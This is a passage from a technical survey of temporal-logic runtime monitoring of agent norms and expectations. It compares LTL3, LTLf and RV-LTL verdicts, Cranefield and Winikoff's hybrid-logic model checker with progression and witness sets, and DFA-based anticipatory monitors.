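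Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, show that this conclusion holds only if a formula's meaning is a truth value. They instead assign each formula a set of traces that establish it and a set that refute it. A trace establishes a disjunction if it establishes either part, or if it is finite and every infinite continuation of it establishes at least one part. Every infinite run establishes F *a* or F ¬*a*, so the empty history establishes their disjunction, which is true from the start. The empty history does not establish F *b* ∨ F ¬*c*, because a run in which *b* never holds and *c* always does establishes neither part. Amjad and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also regard "undecided" as the absence of a truth value rather than a third one.

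### Four verdicts

LTL3 gives no guidance while a formula is undecided, and some formulas stay undecided forever. For example, under the rule that every request must eventually get a response, LTL3 assigns the same value to a system that has answered every request as to one that has ignored them all.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, set out four requirements for a logic that suits monitoring:

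- "Next" should require that a next state exists, except where the formula after it is a tautology.
- The negation of a formula should receive the opposite verdict, and never the same one.
- Impartiality: the monitor must not return a definite "true" or "false" while some continuation could still lead to a different result.
- Anticipation: the monitor must return the definite verdict as soon as all continuations agree.

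LTLf meets the first two requirements but not impartiality or anticipation. LTL3 meets all except the one on negation, because a formula and its negation can both be undecided. Bauer and colleagues combine the two logics into RV-LTL, which uses the LTL3 value when it is true or false and the LTLf value otherwise. This gives the four verdicts that metaconstraints rely on. The original names for "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" were "presumably true" and "presumably false".

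They also find that the strong and weak semantics are not impartial. This is true of each semantics on its own, because a two-valued logic must assign a value even when the outcome is open. However, TruncS uses them as a pair and reports nothing when they disagree, which makes the pair impartial, though it still lacks anticipation.

In RV-LTL, the continuations are infinite. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, define the same four verdicts for LTLf, where each continuation is finite:

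| Verdict on φ after trace τ | τ satisfies φ? | Continuations of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | yes | all satisfy φ |
| Currently satisfied | yes | at least one does not satisfy φ |
| Currently violated | no | at least one satisfies φ |
| Permanently violated | no | none satisfies φ |

The choice between finite and infinite continuations can change the verdict. Suppose a contract requires a lift to be inspected at least once, and each inspection (*r*) to be followed by another: F *r* ∧ G(*r* → X F *r*). An infinite run satisfies this if inspections never stop, so the RV-LTL verdict before the first inspection is "currently violated". No finite trace can satisfy it, because no inspection follows the last one, so the verdict over finite continuations is "permanently violated" from the start. Over infinite runs the formula is equivalent to G F *r*, but in LTLf G F *r* requires only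 an inspection in the last state. A designer who reuses an LTL formula in LTLf may therefore change what the rule requires.

Amjad and colleagues argue that monitors should keep the infinite semantics, because the system's behaviour is infinite even though a monitor observes only a finite part of it. This suits a marketplace with no planned closing date better than a single purchase or an auction, which will end, after which the parties will want a final answer.

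### Three formulas compared

The next table applies all these readings to three formulas, each evaluated from the first state of the history. In G(*o* → F *d*), *d* means that the merchant delivers, so the formula requires every order to be delivered eventually. In F *b* ∧ G ¬*b*, *b* means that a seller discloses the buyer's name. One rule requires disclosure at some point, for instance for tax purposes, and a privacy rule always forbids it. The four verdicts in the last column are the same for finite and infinite continuations.

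| Formula | History so far | Strong | Weak | LTLf | LTL3 | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*o* U *p* | no order, no payment | false | true | false | undecided | currently violated |
| ¬*o* U *p* | nothing, then a payment | true | true | true | true | permanently satisfied |
| ¬*o* U *p* | nothing, then an order without payment | false | false | false | false | permanently violated |
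| G(*o* → F *d*) | an order, no delivery | false | true | false | undecided | currently violated |
| G(*o* → F *d*) | an order, then its delivery | false | true | true | undecided | currently satisfied |
| F *b* ∧ G ¬*b* | no disclosure | false | true | false | false | permanently violated |
| F *b* ∧ G ¬*b* | nothing, then a disclosure | false | false | false | false | permanently violated |

A monitor that uses TruncS reports fulfilment when the strong value is true and violation when the weak value is false. For ¬*o* U *p*, its verdicts match those of LTL3 in every row.

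No finite history can prove that G(*o* → F *d*) is satisfied or violated, because the merchant can still deliver any open order, and after any delivery a new order may come that the merchant never fulfils. The four verdicts show whether an order is currently open. If the norm is written as the rule *o* ▷ F *d*, each order creates its own expectation F *d*, which a delivery conclusively fulfils. Neither method can prove that the merchant has failed to deliver unless the norm has a deadline. If the merchant must deliver in the state of the order or one of the next two, the formula becomes G(*o* → (*d* ∨ X *d* ∨ X X *d*)), and both TruncS and LTL3 yield a violation in the third state without a delivery, counting the state of the order.

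### Conflicting duties

When the seller has incompatible duties, LTL3 and the four-verdict semantics report a violation immediately, because no continuation can satisfy both duties. TruncS reports a problem only once the seller discloses the name, and never if the seller doesn't. The weak semantics evaluates F *b* and G ¬*b* separately. Past the end of the trace, it accepts *b* when evaluating F *b* and ¬*b* when evaluating G ¬*b*, and nothing in its clauses rules out accepting both.

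Verdicts under TruncS can therefore depend on how a designer writes a norm. Bauer and colleagues discuss three formulas that are equivalent over infinite runs. For a ban on entering an archive (*a*), they are G ¬*a*, G(¬*a* ∨ X false) and G(¬*a* ∨ F false). The last two permit entry only if something impossible follows. When a visitor enters, TruncS reports a violation of G ¬*a* at once and of G(¬*a* ∨ X false) one state later, but never of G(¬*a* ∨ F false), because F false always holds weakly. Few designers would write "false" into a norm, but the same effect can arise when several rules combine into a requirement that nobody can meet.

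Eisner and colleagues knew of this limitation, and accepting it reduces the computation needed for model checking. Two hardware specification languages of the time, ForSpec and Sugar 2.0, treated a chip reset differently. In ForSpec, a reset cancelled all outstanding obligations, even impossible ones, as in the weak semantics. Sugar 2.0 required that some continuation could have met them. Model checking is PSPACE-complete with ForSpec's reset operator, but with Sugar 2.0's, the space needed grows as a tower of exponentials in the length of the formula, and each further level of nested resets adds one exponential.

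Cranefield and Winikoff require that a monitor determine fulfilment and violation without information from later states. LTL3 also meets this requirement, since its verdicts depend on all possible continuations and not on the one that actually occurred, so the requirement alone does not favour TruncS over LTL3. The strong semantics does have a practical advantage for them because it builds the value of a formula from the values of its parts, as their model checker does.

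An anticipatory monitor finds a conflict between duties only if it checks them together. Checked separately, F *b* is currently violated and G ¬*b* is currently satisfied, and neither verdict indicates a conflict. The monitor for De Giacomo and colleagues' ticket office can detect the clash between a payment and a cancellation because it also evaluates the two rules together. A system that tracks each expectation separately would miss the clash even with LTL3.

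An early warning is most useful to someone who can still act on it, for example by granting an exemption or releasing the seller from one of the duties. It is a poor basis for a sanction, because when the monitor reports that F *b* ∧ G ¬*b* is permanently violated, the seller has done nothing yet, and the fault may lie with whoever wrote the two rules. An institution that punishes breaches has reason to wait until a particular duty is violated, as TruncS does.

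### Safety, co-safety and monitorability

Whether a monitor can ever reach a definite verdict depends on the property. A property is a *safety* property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect each violation at some finite point. It is a *co-safety* property if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, so a monitor can detect each success at some finite point. G ¬*a* is a safety property, and F *p* is a co-safety property. X *p* is both, because the second state determines whether it holds.

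The merchant's constraint ¬*o* U *p* is co-safety but not safety, because a customer who never pays and never orders again violates it without a bad prefix. If the designer replaces U with W, that customer complies and the constraint becomes a safety property. A monitor can detect the same things under either version. It can detect a second order before payment, but it can't determine whether a customer who neither pays nor orders again complies with the constraint.

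Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an *ugly prefix* if no finite continuation turns it into a good or a bad one. An LTL3 monitor can stop after an ugly prefix, since it will never reach a true or false verdict. A property is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. An undecided history is not always ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives the example of *p* U *q* after a series of states in which only *p* holds, where the next state may still satisfy or violate the property. Every history is ugly for G(*o* → F *d*), including the empty one.

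Some properties become impossible to monitor partway through. For example, X *d* ∨ G F *d* requires a supplier to deliver tomorrow or, failing that, to deliver infinitely often. A delivery tomorrow satisfies the property. Without one, the supplier must satisfy G F *d*, which no finite history can prove or refute. The property is therefore not monitorable by the definition above, although a monitor would still be useful for the first two states.

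All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others, such as Bauer and colleagues' example ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G *p*. Suppose that *p* means a contractor is working, *q* that the contractor is on standby, and *r* that the client signs off the job. The contractor must work or stand by until the client signs off, or else work forever. If the client never signs off, working forever satisfies the formula without producing a good prefix, so the formula is not co-safety. It is not safety either, because standing by forever violates it without producing a bad prefix. The formula is still monitorable because, at any undecided point, a signature would make it true and a state with no work, standby or signature would make it false.

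Properties that cannot be monitored are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built LTL3 monitors for 97 formulas from specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had collected in a survey of concurrent and reactive systems. For 43 of them (44 according to a later passage in the paper), the monitor had a single state that always returns "undecided". The formulas describe software rather than norms, but "every request eventually gets a response" has the same form as many duties between agents.

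### Why every LTLf formula can be monitored

According to Winkler and colleagues, every LTLf formula is monitorable with the four verdicts, whereas some LTL formulas are not. "Monitorable" cannot mean here that a permanent verdict is always possible, because in LTLf too, the verdict on G(*o* → F *d*) switches between currently violated and currently satisfied as orders and deliveries come in, and no finite trace makes either verdict permanent.

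The temporary verdicts mean different things over infinite runs and in LTLf. Over infinite runs, "currently satisfied" is a presumption about a run that nobody will ever see in full. If the verdict on G(*o* → F *d*) keeps alternating, the monitor can never determine whether the run satisfies the formula. In LTLf, "currently satisfied" describes the recorded trace and means that the agents have complied if the interaction ends now. Since every interaction ends after finitely many states, the last temporary verdict becomes the final one. For formulas built from simple propositions, a program can always compute which of the four verdicts applies, using automata or formula rewriting. With arithmetic constraints, such as a requirement that each bid exceed the previous one, the problem is undecidable in general.

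The guarantee therefore depends on the monitor being able to recognise when the trace ends. A marketplace could make this possible by dividing its trade into sessions and treating any order still open at closing time as a breach. Closing time would then give the merchant the deadline that G(*o* → F *d*) lacks.

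## Checking a recorded history with a model checker

TruncS determines whether one expectation is fulfilled or violated in one state. A monitor must also work out which expectations are active in that state, where each one came from, and how much of it remains to be done. Cranefield and Winikoff define all of this within the logic, so a model checker can compute it by evaluating formulas. Cranefield's earlier system did this with a purpose-written algorithm, but there was no logical definition to check its results against.

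### Exp, Fulf and Viol in full

In their full form, the three operators each take four arguments. Exp(λ, ρ, *n*, φ) means that the rule λ ▷ ρ fired in the state named *n*, and that the resulting expectation now has the form φ. The name *n* is a nominal, a proposition that is true in exactly one state. Nominals come from hybrid logic, which extends temporal logic with names for states. In the merchant's trace, s1 to s4 can be nominals.

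Exp(λ, ρ, *n*, φ) is true in state i in either of two cases:

- The rule fires now. This means that *n* names state i, TruncS λ is true there, and φ is ρ itself.
- The expectation carries over. This means that in state i − 1, Exp(λ, ρ, *n*, ψ) was true for some ψ, neither TruncS ψ nor TruncS ¬ψ was true, and ψ progresses to φ.

"Progresses" means the checker rewrites the formula for the next state, as the next subsection explains. Fulf and Viol take the same four arguments and each add one condition to Exp. Fulf requires TruncS φ to be true in the current state, and Viol requires TruncS ¬φ to be true there.

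An expectation is therefore still active in the state that settles it but not in the next, so it can be fulfilled or violated only once. Cranefield and Winikoff note in the report version that an agent might want to be told about repeated violations of a rule that something should always hold. Reporting them requires a rule that fires in every state, such as true ▷ ¬*a* for the archive.

Users normally need only the two-argument forms from earlier sections. Exp(λ, ρ) is true if some *n* and φ make the four-argument version true, and likewise for Fulf and Viol. The 2008 paper calls these forms ExistsExp, ExistsFulf and ExistsViol.

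The rule appears only as a pair of arguments in the query, so it does not have to be built into the checker. Cranefield and Winikoff call the operators hypothetical because a query determines what would be expected if such a rule existed. An auditor can therefore test an old log against a rule devised after the log was made. However, a reported violation does not show that the agents were ever bound by the rule, so the auditor has to establish that separately.

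### Progression

Bacchus and Kabanza developed progression for TLPlan, a planning program that used a temporal formula to restrict which plans it would consider. Each time TLPlan added an action to a plan, it rewrote the formula into the constraint that the rest of the plan had to satisfy. They proved that the rewriting loses nothing. For any run with states w₀, w₁, … and any formula *f* of their logic with bounded quantifiers,

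*f* is true in wᵢ if and only if Progress(*f*, wᵢ) is true in wᵢ₊₁.

Cranefield and Winikoff turn this function into an operator of the logic. Progress(φ, ψ) is true in state i if, in every infinite continuation of the history up to i, φ has the same truth value in state i as ψ has in state i + 1. Any formula equivalent to a suitable ψ also meets this condition, so the checker uses fixed rules to construct one. In the table, φ′ and ψ′ are the results of progressing φ and ψ.

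| Formula in the current state | Formula for the next state |
|---|---|
| *p* | "true" if *p* is true in the current state, otherwise "false" |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ′ ∧ ψ′ |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′ |
| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The rule for U follows from the operator's meaning. For φ U ψ to be true now, either ψ must be true now, or φ must be true now and φ U ψ must be true in the next state. After applying the rules, the checker simplifies the result by removing "true" and "false" wherever they occur inside a larger formula.

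Take the merchant's constraint. The order in s1 creates the expectation X(¬*o* U *p*), which progresses to ¬*o* U *p* for s2. In s2 the customer neither orders nor pays, so *p* becomes "false" and ¬*o* becomes "true". The result is

false ∨ (true ∧ (¬*o* U *p*))

which simplifies to ¬*o* U *p*. The expectation for s3 is thus the same as for s2, as it should be, since nothing has happened. Had the customer ordered again in s2, ¬*o* would have become "false" and the whole formula would have simplified to "false".

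The rules for past operators work differently, postponing evaluation by adding a Y to the formula. A state that is one step back now will be two steps back from the next state, so Y φ progresses to Y Y φ. Likewise, φ S ψ progresses to Y(φ S ψ). The formula gets longer with each state. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this with two base cases. A formula that is already strongly true progresses to "true", and one whose negation is strongly true progresses to "false". One of these cases always applies to a formula about the past, because its truth never depends on a later state.

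A monitor could also leave the expectation in its original form, as Verdicchio and Colombetti do in their logic of commitments. There, a promise made in s1 that *p* will hold two states later remains X X *p* throughout. The formula that evaluates it refers back to the event that created the commitment and interprets the content from that point. With progression, the same promise becomes X *p* in s2 and *p* in s3. Cranefield and Winikoff find this more intuitive because it states what is still owed at the current state. The original wording could matter in a dispute, and the four-argument Exp also preserves it, because ρ and *n* stay fixed while φ changes.

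### The Hybrid Logics Model Checker

Cranefield and Winikoff built their checker by extending the Hybrid Logics Model Checker (HLMC), a program by Luigi Dragone. HLMC reads a model from an XML file and a formula from a line of text, then lists every state in which the formula is true, which suits offline monitoring.

HLMC is based on two algorithms by Franceschet and de Rijke. The simpler one, MCLITE, works from the bottom up. To check ¬*o* U *p*, it labels every state with the truth values of *o* and *p*, uses those labels to compute ¬*o*, and then computes the whole formula. Its running time is O(k·n·m), where k is the length of the formula, n the number of states, and m the number of pairs in the relation that connects the states. The value of m depends on which relation is used. In a history of 1,000 states, "next state" has 999 pairs, while "later than", which the original algorithms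 assume, has 499,500. The extended checker uses "next state" and verifies that the model it receives is a single path.

MCLITE cannot handle binders, which give a temporary name to a state. The binder ↓x names the current state x, and @x φ means that φ is true in the state named x. For example, ↓x F(*d* ∧ @x *o*) is true if the merchant delivers now or later and the customer ordered in the state where the evaluation began. A bottom-up algorithm cannot evaluate @x *o* because its value depends on which state x names, which only the enclosing formula determines.

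The second algorithm, MCFULL, therefore starts from the outermost operator and works inwards. When it reaches a binder, it labels the inner formula once for each state that x could name. With 1,000 states, one binder can require 1,000 rounds of labelling, and two nested binders can require a million. MCFULL needs only polynomial space, but its running time grows exponentially with how deeply the binders are nested. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for any version of the language that combines binders freely with temporal operators.

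Rules of expectation need few of the hybrid constructs. Cranefield and Winikoff acknowledge that constructs other than nominals have limited value on a linear history, though they expected binders to become useful once the logic included clock times. They chose HLMC because Franceschet and de Rijke present MCFULL as a general framework, to which a developer can add a labelling procedure for each new temporal operator. They had to add procedures even for U and S, which both algorithms support but HLMC did not.

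### A label for every cut-off point

HLMC's original labels hold a single truth value, which is not enough for TruncS. In s2 of the merchant's trace, it is not yet known whether the customer will pay in the next state, so X *p* is weakly but not strongly true. In s3 the payment has arrived, and a rule whose condition contains Y X *p* may use the fact that X *p* was true in s2. The checker therefore needs two truth values for X *p* in s2, one for a history that ends in s2 and one for a history that ends in s3.

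Cranefield and Winikoff replace the truth value with a *generalised label*. The label for a formula in state i contains a pair of values, weak then strong, for each point at which the history might end, from state i to the last recorded state. The table shows some of the labels for the merchant's trace, with a dash where the history would end before the state being labelled.

| Formula and state | Ends in s1 | Ends in s2 | Ends in s3 | Ends in s4 |
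|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* in s3 | – | – | true, true | true, true |
| ¬*o* U *p* in s2 | – | true, false | true, true | true, true |
| X(¬*o* U *p*) in s1 | true, false | true, false | true, true | true, true |
| X(¬*o* U *p*) in s4 | – | – | – | true, false |

To evaluate TruncS φ in a state, the checker reads the strong value from the first pair in that state's label. For X(¬*o* U *p*) in s1, the first pair is (true, false), so the expectation is open. The last pair in the same row, (true, true), matches the premature result of the standard semantics on the full log.

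Most operators have simple labelling rules:

- ∧ and ∨ combine two labels pair by pair.
- ¬ negates both values in each pair and swaps them. An undecided pair (true, false) therefore stays (true, false), while (true, true) becomes (false, false).
- X takes the label of the next state and puts the pair (true, false) in front of it, because a history that ends now has no next state.
- Y takes the label of the previous state and removes the pair for a history that ends there.

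Storing these labels in full would take n(n + 1)/2 pairs per subformula for a history of n states, which is 10 pairs for the merchant's trace and 500,500 for a history of 1,000 states. The program instead stores a pair only when it differs from the one before it. Strong truth and weak falsity both persist however the history is extended, so a label made with the operators described here can change at most once, from (true, false) to either (true, true) or (false, false), and needs at most two stored pairs.

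### The label for "until"

To evaluate φ U ψ in state i, the checker considers each state k from i to the end of the log. For each k, it uses ∧ to combine the label of ψ in state k with the labels of φ in all states from i to k − 1. It then uses ∨ to combine the results for all k. This covers the cases where ψ occurs.

The weak semantics treats U like W, so φ U ψ is also weakly true if φ holds in every state up to the end of the history. To cover this case, Cranefield and Winikoff also count φ in state k, but combine its value with the pair (true, false), which keeps the weak value and makes the strong value false.

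The label for ¬*o* U *p* in s2 comes out as follows:

- k = 2: the customer does not pay in s2, but does not order either. If the history ends there, the mask gives (true, false).
- k = 3: the customer pays in s3 and did not order in s2. This gives (true, true) for histories that end in s3 or s4.
- k = 4: the customer orders and does not pay in s4, so this state contributes nothing.

Joining the three results gives the row in the table.

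The mask must apply only to a history that ends exactly in state k, but the published formula writes it as ⟨k: (true, false)⟩, and under the paper's shorthand a pair stays in force for all later end points until another pair replaces it. Suppose a customer does nothing in the first state and orders without paying in the second. For the first state, ¬*o* U *p* is weakly true if the history ends there and weakly false if it ends one state later. If the mask stayed in force, the second value would wrongly remain true. The merchant scenarios do not reveal the problem, because TruncS reads only the first pair of a label. It would affect a formula such as Y ¬(¬*o* U *p*), where a past operator is applied to a formula containing an "until".

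A programmer can avoid the mask by working backwards from the end of the log. Since φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)), the label of φ U ψ in each state follows from the labels of φ and ψ there and the label already computed for the next state. The pair (true, false) that X puts in front then replaces the mask. This method also takes one step per state, whereas the published formula compares every state with all later ones.

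### Witness sets

A label shows whether an expectation exists in a state, but a user will want to know which one. The checker therefore also computes a *witness set* for each state. Each witness is a pair (*n*, φ), which gives the state in which the rule fired and the current form of the expectation. The checker goes through the history from the first state to the last and builds each set from two sources:

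- If TruncS λ is true in the current state, it adds the pair consisting of that state's name and ρ.
- For every witness in the previous state that was neither fulfilled nor violated there, it progresses the formula and keeps the name.

The witnesses for Fulf are the pairs (*n*, φ) in this set for which TruncS φ is true, and the witnesses for Viol are the pairs in this set for which TruncS ¬φ is true. If an operator has no witnesses, it is false in that state.

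The names distinguish expectations that have the same content. Under the rule *o* ▷ F *d*, a customer who orders in s1 and again in s2 creates two expectations that are both F *d* in s2. Without the names, the set would contain F *d* only once, and the user could not tell that two orders were open.

### The merchant's two scenarios

Cranefield and Winikoff ran the extended checker with the merchant's rule on two histories. The first is the four-state trace used so far, and the second adds an order in s2. The table combines the program's output for the three operators.

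| State | Without an order in s2 | With an order in s2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | (s1, X(¬*o* U *p*)): open | (s1, X(¬*o* U *p*)): open |
| s2 | (s1, ¬*o* U *p*): open | (s1, ¬*o* U *p*): violated; (s2, X(¬*o* U *p*)): open |
| s3 | (s1, ¬*o* U *p*): fulfilled | (s2, ¬*o* U *p*): fulfilled |
| s4 | (s4, X(¬*o* U *p*)): open | (s4, X(¬*o* U *p*)): open |

The first scenario repeats the steps from the subsection on progression. The expectation reaches s3 as ¬*o* U *p*. The payment makes it strongly true, so the set for s4 contains only the new expectation from the order in s4.

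In the second scenario, the set for s2 has two witnesses, because the order in s2 violates the expectation from s1 and also triggers the rule again. When the checker moves to s3, it drops the violated witness and progresses the other to ¬*o* U *p*, which the payment then fulfils.

One payment thus fulfils the expectation from the second order, while the violation concerning the first remains recorded. The checker cannot determine which of the two orders the customer paid for, because *o* and *p* are plain propositions without order numbers or amounts. To track several orders or customers, a designer would need separate propositions for each. Cranefield's earlier rule language had predicates and restricted quantifiers, which Cranefield and Winikoff gave up because HLMC is propositional. They planned to restore a limited form of quantification later.

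The table in the subsection on cut-off points shows the outcome of the first scenario in its first row for X(¬*o* U *p*). The strong value for s1 becomes true when the history ends in s3, which is where the checker reports fulfilment. This match holds generally for the operators in this section, because progression changes neither the strong nor the weak value of a formula on any longer history. An offline checker could therefore use the labels alone to find the state in which each expectation is settled. Progression adds a readable statement of what remains to be done at each point, and it lets an online monitor continue without going back to the state in which the rule fired.

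### Why rules can refer to other rules

The 2008 version did not allow Exp, Fulf or Viol inside a rule. Cranefield and colleagues later considered the two places where a nested operator can appear and showed that this restriction was unnecessary. Lifting it allows contrary-to-duty rules such as the library fine.

The checker evaluates everything in a rule's condition with TruncS, so a nested operator must have a definite value without any later states. Exp meets this requirement because its value depends only on the name of the current state, TruncS formulas in the current and previous states, and Exp and Progress in the previous state. Fulf and Viol also meet it, since they add only one more TruncS formula.

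The checker must also be able to progress the operator nested in a rule's constraint. The operator's value is already definite, so one of the two base cases applies and the operator progresses to "true" or "false". In Viol(*b*, ρ) ▷ *f*, for instance, the checker first determines whether someone has just violated the return rule, then treats the answer like any other proposition.

Nested rules also cannot refer to themselves. A nested operator contains the full text of the rule it refers to, so a rule that expects its own violation, for example, would have to contain itself. Because a nested rule is always shorter than the rule around it, the checker can always evaluate the innermost rule first and work outwards.

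The policy of fulfilling a rule within a chosen period shows how this works. Cranefield and colleagues tested it with a checker written in Python, in which a formula is a nested list with the operator first. The inner rule is *p* ▷ F *q*, and the program counts the four states from s0 to s3, with *p* true in s1 and *q* in s3:

```
f = Formula(('Fulf', 'p', ('U', True, 'q')))
m = Model(4, {'p': {1}, 'q': {3}})
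```

The program finds that *f* is true only in s3. The policy, which requires fulfilment before s3, places this formula inside another rule:

Fulf(s1, ¬s3 U (¬s3 ∧ Fulf(*p*, F *q*)))

The condition is the nominal s1, so the outer rule fires exactly once. The inner Fulf first becomes true in s3, where ¬s3 is false, so the program returns "false" for all four states. Under the definitions, the corresponding Viol query would be true in s3, which is more useful to an agent that needs to detect when it has broken its own policy.

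### How hard path checking is

Model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete in general, but for a fixed formula the time grows only linearly with the size of the model. The difficulty also depends on the model's shape, because the known proof of PSPACE-hardness encodes the computations of a Turing machine as paths through the model and so needs a model that offers enough choices. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner show in *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* that the problem is PSPACE-hard only if the model has two different loops within one strongly connected component, a part in which every state can reach every other. A run of such a model can switch between the loops repeatedly. Without this structure, the problem is in coNP.

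A recorded history has no loops and no choices. Kuhtz and Finkbeiner had already shown that checking a single finite path is in AC¹(logDCFL), a class within NC. Problems in NC can be solved very quickly in parallel, in time that grows with a power of the logarithm of the input size, using a number of processors that grows polynomially. Whether path checking was this easy had been an open problem. Their proof uses Boolean circuits instead of the usual automata, because automata constructions seemed unable to give a bound this low.

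An authority with a large archive of logs could therefore, in principle, split the path checking of even a single log among many processors. Splitting the work does little for an online monitor, which has to wait for each state to arrive. The result applies to standard formulas on a finite path and does not cover the witness sets.

### What the extension adds to the cost

Cranefield and Winikoff left the analysis of their modified algorithms to future work, but some running times follow from the definitions. If a program stores each label as at most two pairs and computes "until" backwards, labelling a rule without nested operators takes time proportional to k·n, the length of the formula times the number of states. The generalised labels then take only a constant factor longer to compute than ordinary ones.

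The witness sets can take more work to compute, because the checker progresses every open expectation in every state. Suppose a rule fires in each of 1,000 states and nothing settles the expectations. The last set then has 1,000 members, and the sets together have 500,500 members. The merchant's rule never causes this, since each new order violates the expectation from the previous order. A rule such as *o* ▷ F *d* can cause it if orders accumulate without deliveries.

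The formulas can also grow. If a designer writes the delivery rule as one standing expectation, G(*o* → F *d*), each order before the first delivery adds another F *d* to the formula, so after 100 such orders it contains 100 identical copies of F *d*. The simplification that Cranefield and Winikoff describe removes only "true" and "false", so a practical program should also remove duplicates.

### From offline to online

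The definitions suit both online and offline monitoring, but the first implementation worked only offline. When Cranefield and Li connected the monitor to Second Life in 2009, they had to restart it with the complete history each time a new state arrived. Over a history of 1,000 states, the monitor would therefore process 500,500 states in total. They reported that they were developing an online mode. According to Cranefield and colleagues, the later version of the method, published in the *Journal of Logic and Computation*, can determine the values of the operators incrementally as new states arrive.

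To run incrementally, the monitor can keep the current witness set and progress it when a state arrives. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an agent could also use the checker to compare actions before choosing one. For each action, the agent would append the resulting state to the history so far and check which expectations would be fulfilled or violated. Their framework would first need a way to record which agent is responsible for each expectation.

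Ranathunga, Cranefield and Purvis (2011) explain in *Integrating Expectation Handling into Jason* that the monitor was also limited to one rule at a time, so their system started a separate copy of it for each rule. Cranefield and Winikoff had thought it would be easy to check several rules at once by joining the queries with "or". That works for a single pass over a log, but an agent platform also has to add and remove rules while the interaction continues.

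### What nobody measured

Cranefield and Winikoff's 2008 paper reports no running times or memory figures and lists empirical evaluation as future work. Its only test cases are the two merchant scenarios, with four states each, and the 2011 Python example also has four states. The programs give the intended answers on these histories, which are short enough to check by hand. The examples don't show how long a history can get, or how many expectations can be active at once, before the checker becomes too slow to be useful.

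Cranefield and Winikoff gave two reasons for using a model checker. Such software already has optimisations built in, and it offers a well-studied framework. Their extension replaced the labels at the centre of HLMC, and they did not compare its speed with Cranefield's earlier algorithm or an automata-based monitor, which weakens the first reason. The second is better supported, since Cranefield and colleagues could justify nested rules from the definitions alone.

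## Monitors built from automata and from formula rewriting

Cranefield and Winikoff's checker evaluates formulas on a history that the agents have already produced. The standard technique for anticipatory monitors, whose verdicts take account of every possible continuation, does most of the computation before the first event, by translating the rule into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA is a machine with finitely many states and exactly one move from each state for each input. While the agents interact, the monitor stores only the DFA's current state and makes one move for each state added to the trace.

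### A DFA for the merchant's constraint

Progression, the rewriting of a formula into what remains to be satisfied, shows which states the DFA for ¬*o* U *p* needs. The formula progresses to itself if the customer neither orders nor pays, to "true" if the customer pays, and to "false" if the customer orders without paying. "True" and "false" progress only to themselves, so no other formulas can arise. Each of the three formulas becomes a DFA state:

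| DFA state | No order, no payment | Payment, with or without an order | Order without payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (¬*o* U *p*) | waiting | paid | broken | currently violated |
| paid ("true") | paid | paid | paid | permanently satisfied |
| broken ("false") | broken | broken | broken | permanently violated |

A DFA state is accepting if a trace that ends there satisfies the formula. Here only "paid" is accepting. Winkler and colleagues assign the verdicts by checking which other DFA states the automaton can still reach:

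- An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if every reachable state is accepting, and "currently satisfied" otherwise.
- A non-accepting state means "permanently violated" if no reachable state is accepting, and "currently violated" otherwise.

In the merchant's trace, the monitor starts the DFA in "waiting" just before it reads s2, and the payment in s3 moves it to "paid".

If the designer replaces U with W, "waiting" becomes an accepting state and its verdict changes to "currently satisfied". Maggi, Montali and colleagues, in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic* (2011), use a DFA of this shape for the rule that an investor may receive a high yield only after buying stocks. They call a DFA labelled with verdicts a coloured automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues later proved the method correct. They wrote a separate formula for each of the four verdicts and showed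 that the resulting automata differ only in which states are accepting. One automaton with four colours can therefore replace all four.

### How large the automaton can become

Once the DFA is built, each move takes constant time, however complicated the rule, but building it can be difficult. In De Giacomo and colleagues' construction, the subformulas of the rule are the states of an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches at once and require all of them to succeed. A nondeterministic automaton for the same rule needs a state for each relevant set of subformulas, up to 2ⁿ states for n subformulas. Making that automaton deterministic can require a state for each set of its states, up to 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. With five subformulas, the bounds are 32 states for the nondeterministic automaton and about 4.3 billion for the DFA.

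The last step can greatly increase the number of states because a nondeterministic automaton can guess, whereas a DFA has to track every possibility. Suppose a seller must confirm the price exactly ten states from the end of a session, counting the last state as the first. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which confirmation is the right one and count nine more states, which requires 11 automaton states in all. Because the session could end at any point, a DFA must store which of the last ten states contained a confirmation, and this requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 automaton states. The doubly exponential worst case arises when the nondeterministic automaton is itself exponentially large.

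Few single norms come anywhere near this bound, but a monitor that must detect conflicts needs one automaton for all the rules together. The simplest way to get it is to combine the automata of the individual rules, which multiplies their sizes. Maggi and colleagues' main example has four rules:

- An investor who receives money must invest it in bonds or stocks before receiving more.
- An investor who chooses low risk must buy bonds afterwards.
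- An investor may receive a high yield only after buying stocks.
- An investor may not both buy bonds and receive a high yield.

Their automata have three, two, three and four states, so the combined automaton has at most 72. Ten rules whose automata have three states each could produce a combined automaton with 59,049 states.

The combined automaton detects a conflict if the investor buys stocks, receives a high yield and then chooses low risk. The second rule then requires bonds and the fourth forbids them, although neither rule is permanently violated on its own. Maggi and colleagues also label each combined state with the status of every individual rule, so the monitor can show which rules conflict.

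### Spoletini and Verdicchio's commitment monitor

An alternating automaton avoids the two exponential steps because its size stays polynomial in the length of the formula. Paola Spoletini and Mario Verdicchio used this type of automaton to monitor agents' commitments. The version in their 2009 paper, *An automata-based monitoring technique for commitment-based multi-agent systems*, protects a single agent throughout its time in an open system. One module, the Word Composer, observes messages, keeps track of significant past interactions and produces time-stamped "words" (sequences of inputs, in automata theory). Another module, the Word Analyzer, matches these words against properties in linear temporal logic.

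The properties may contain both past and future operators. Cranefield and colleagues explain how the monitor handles the combination:

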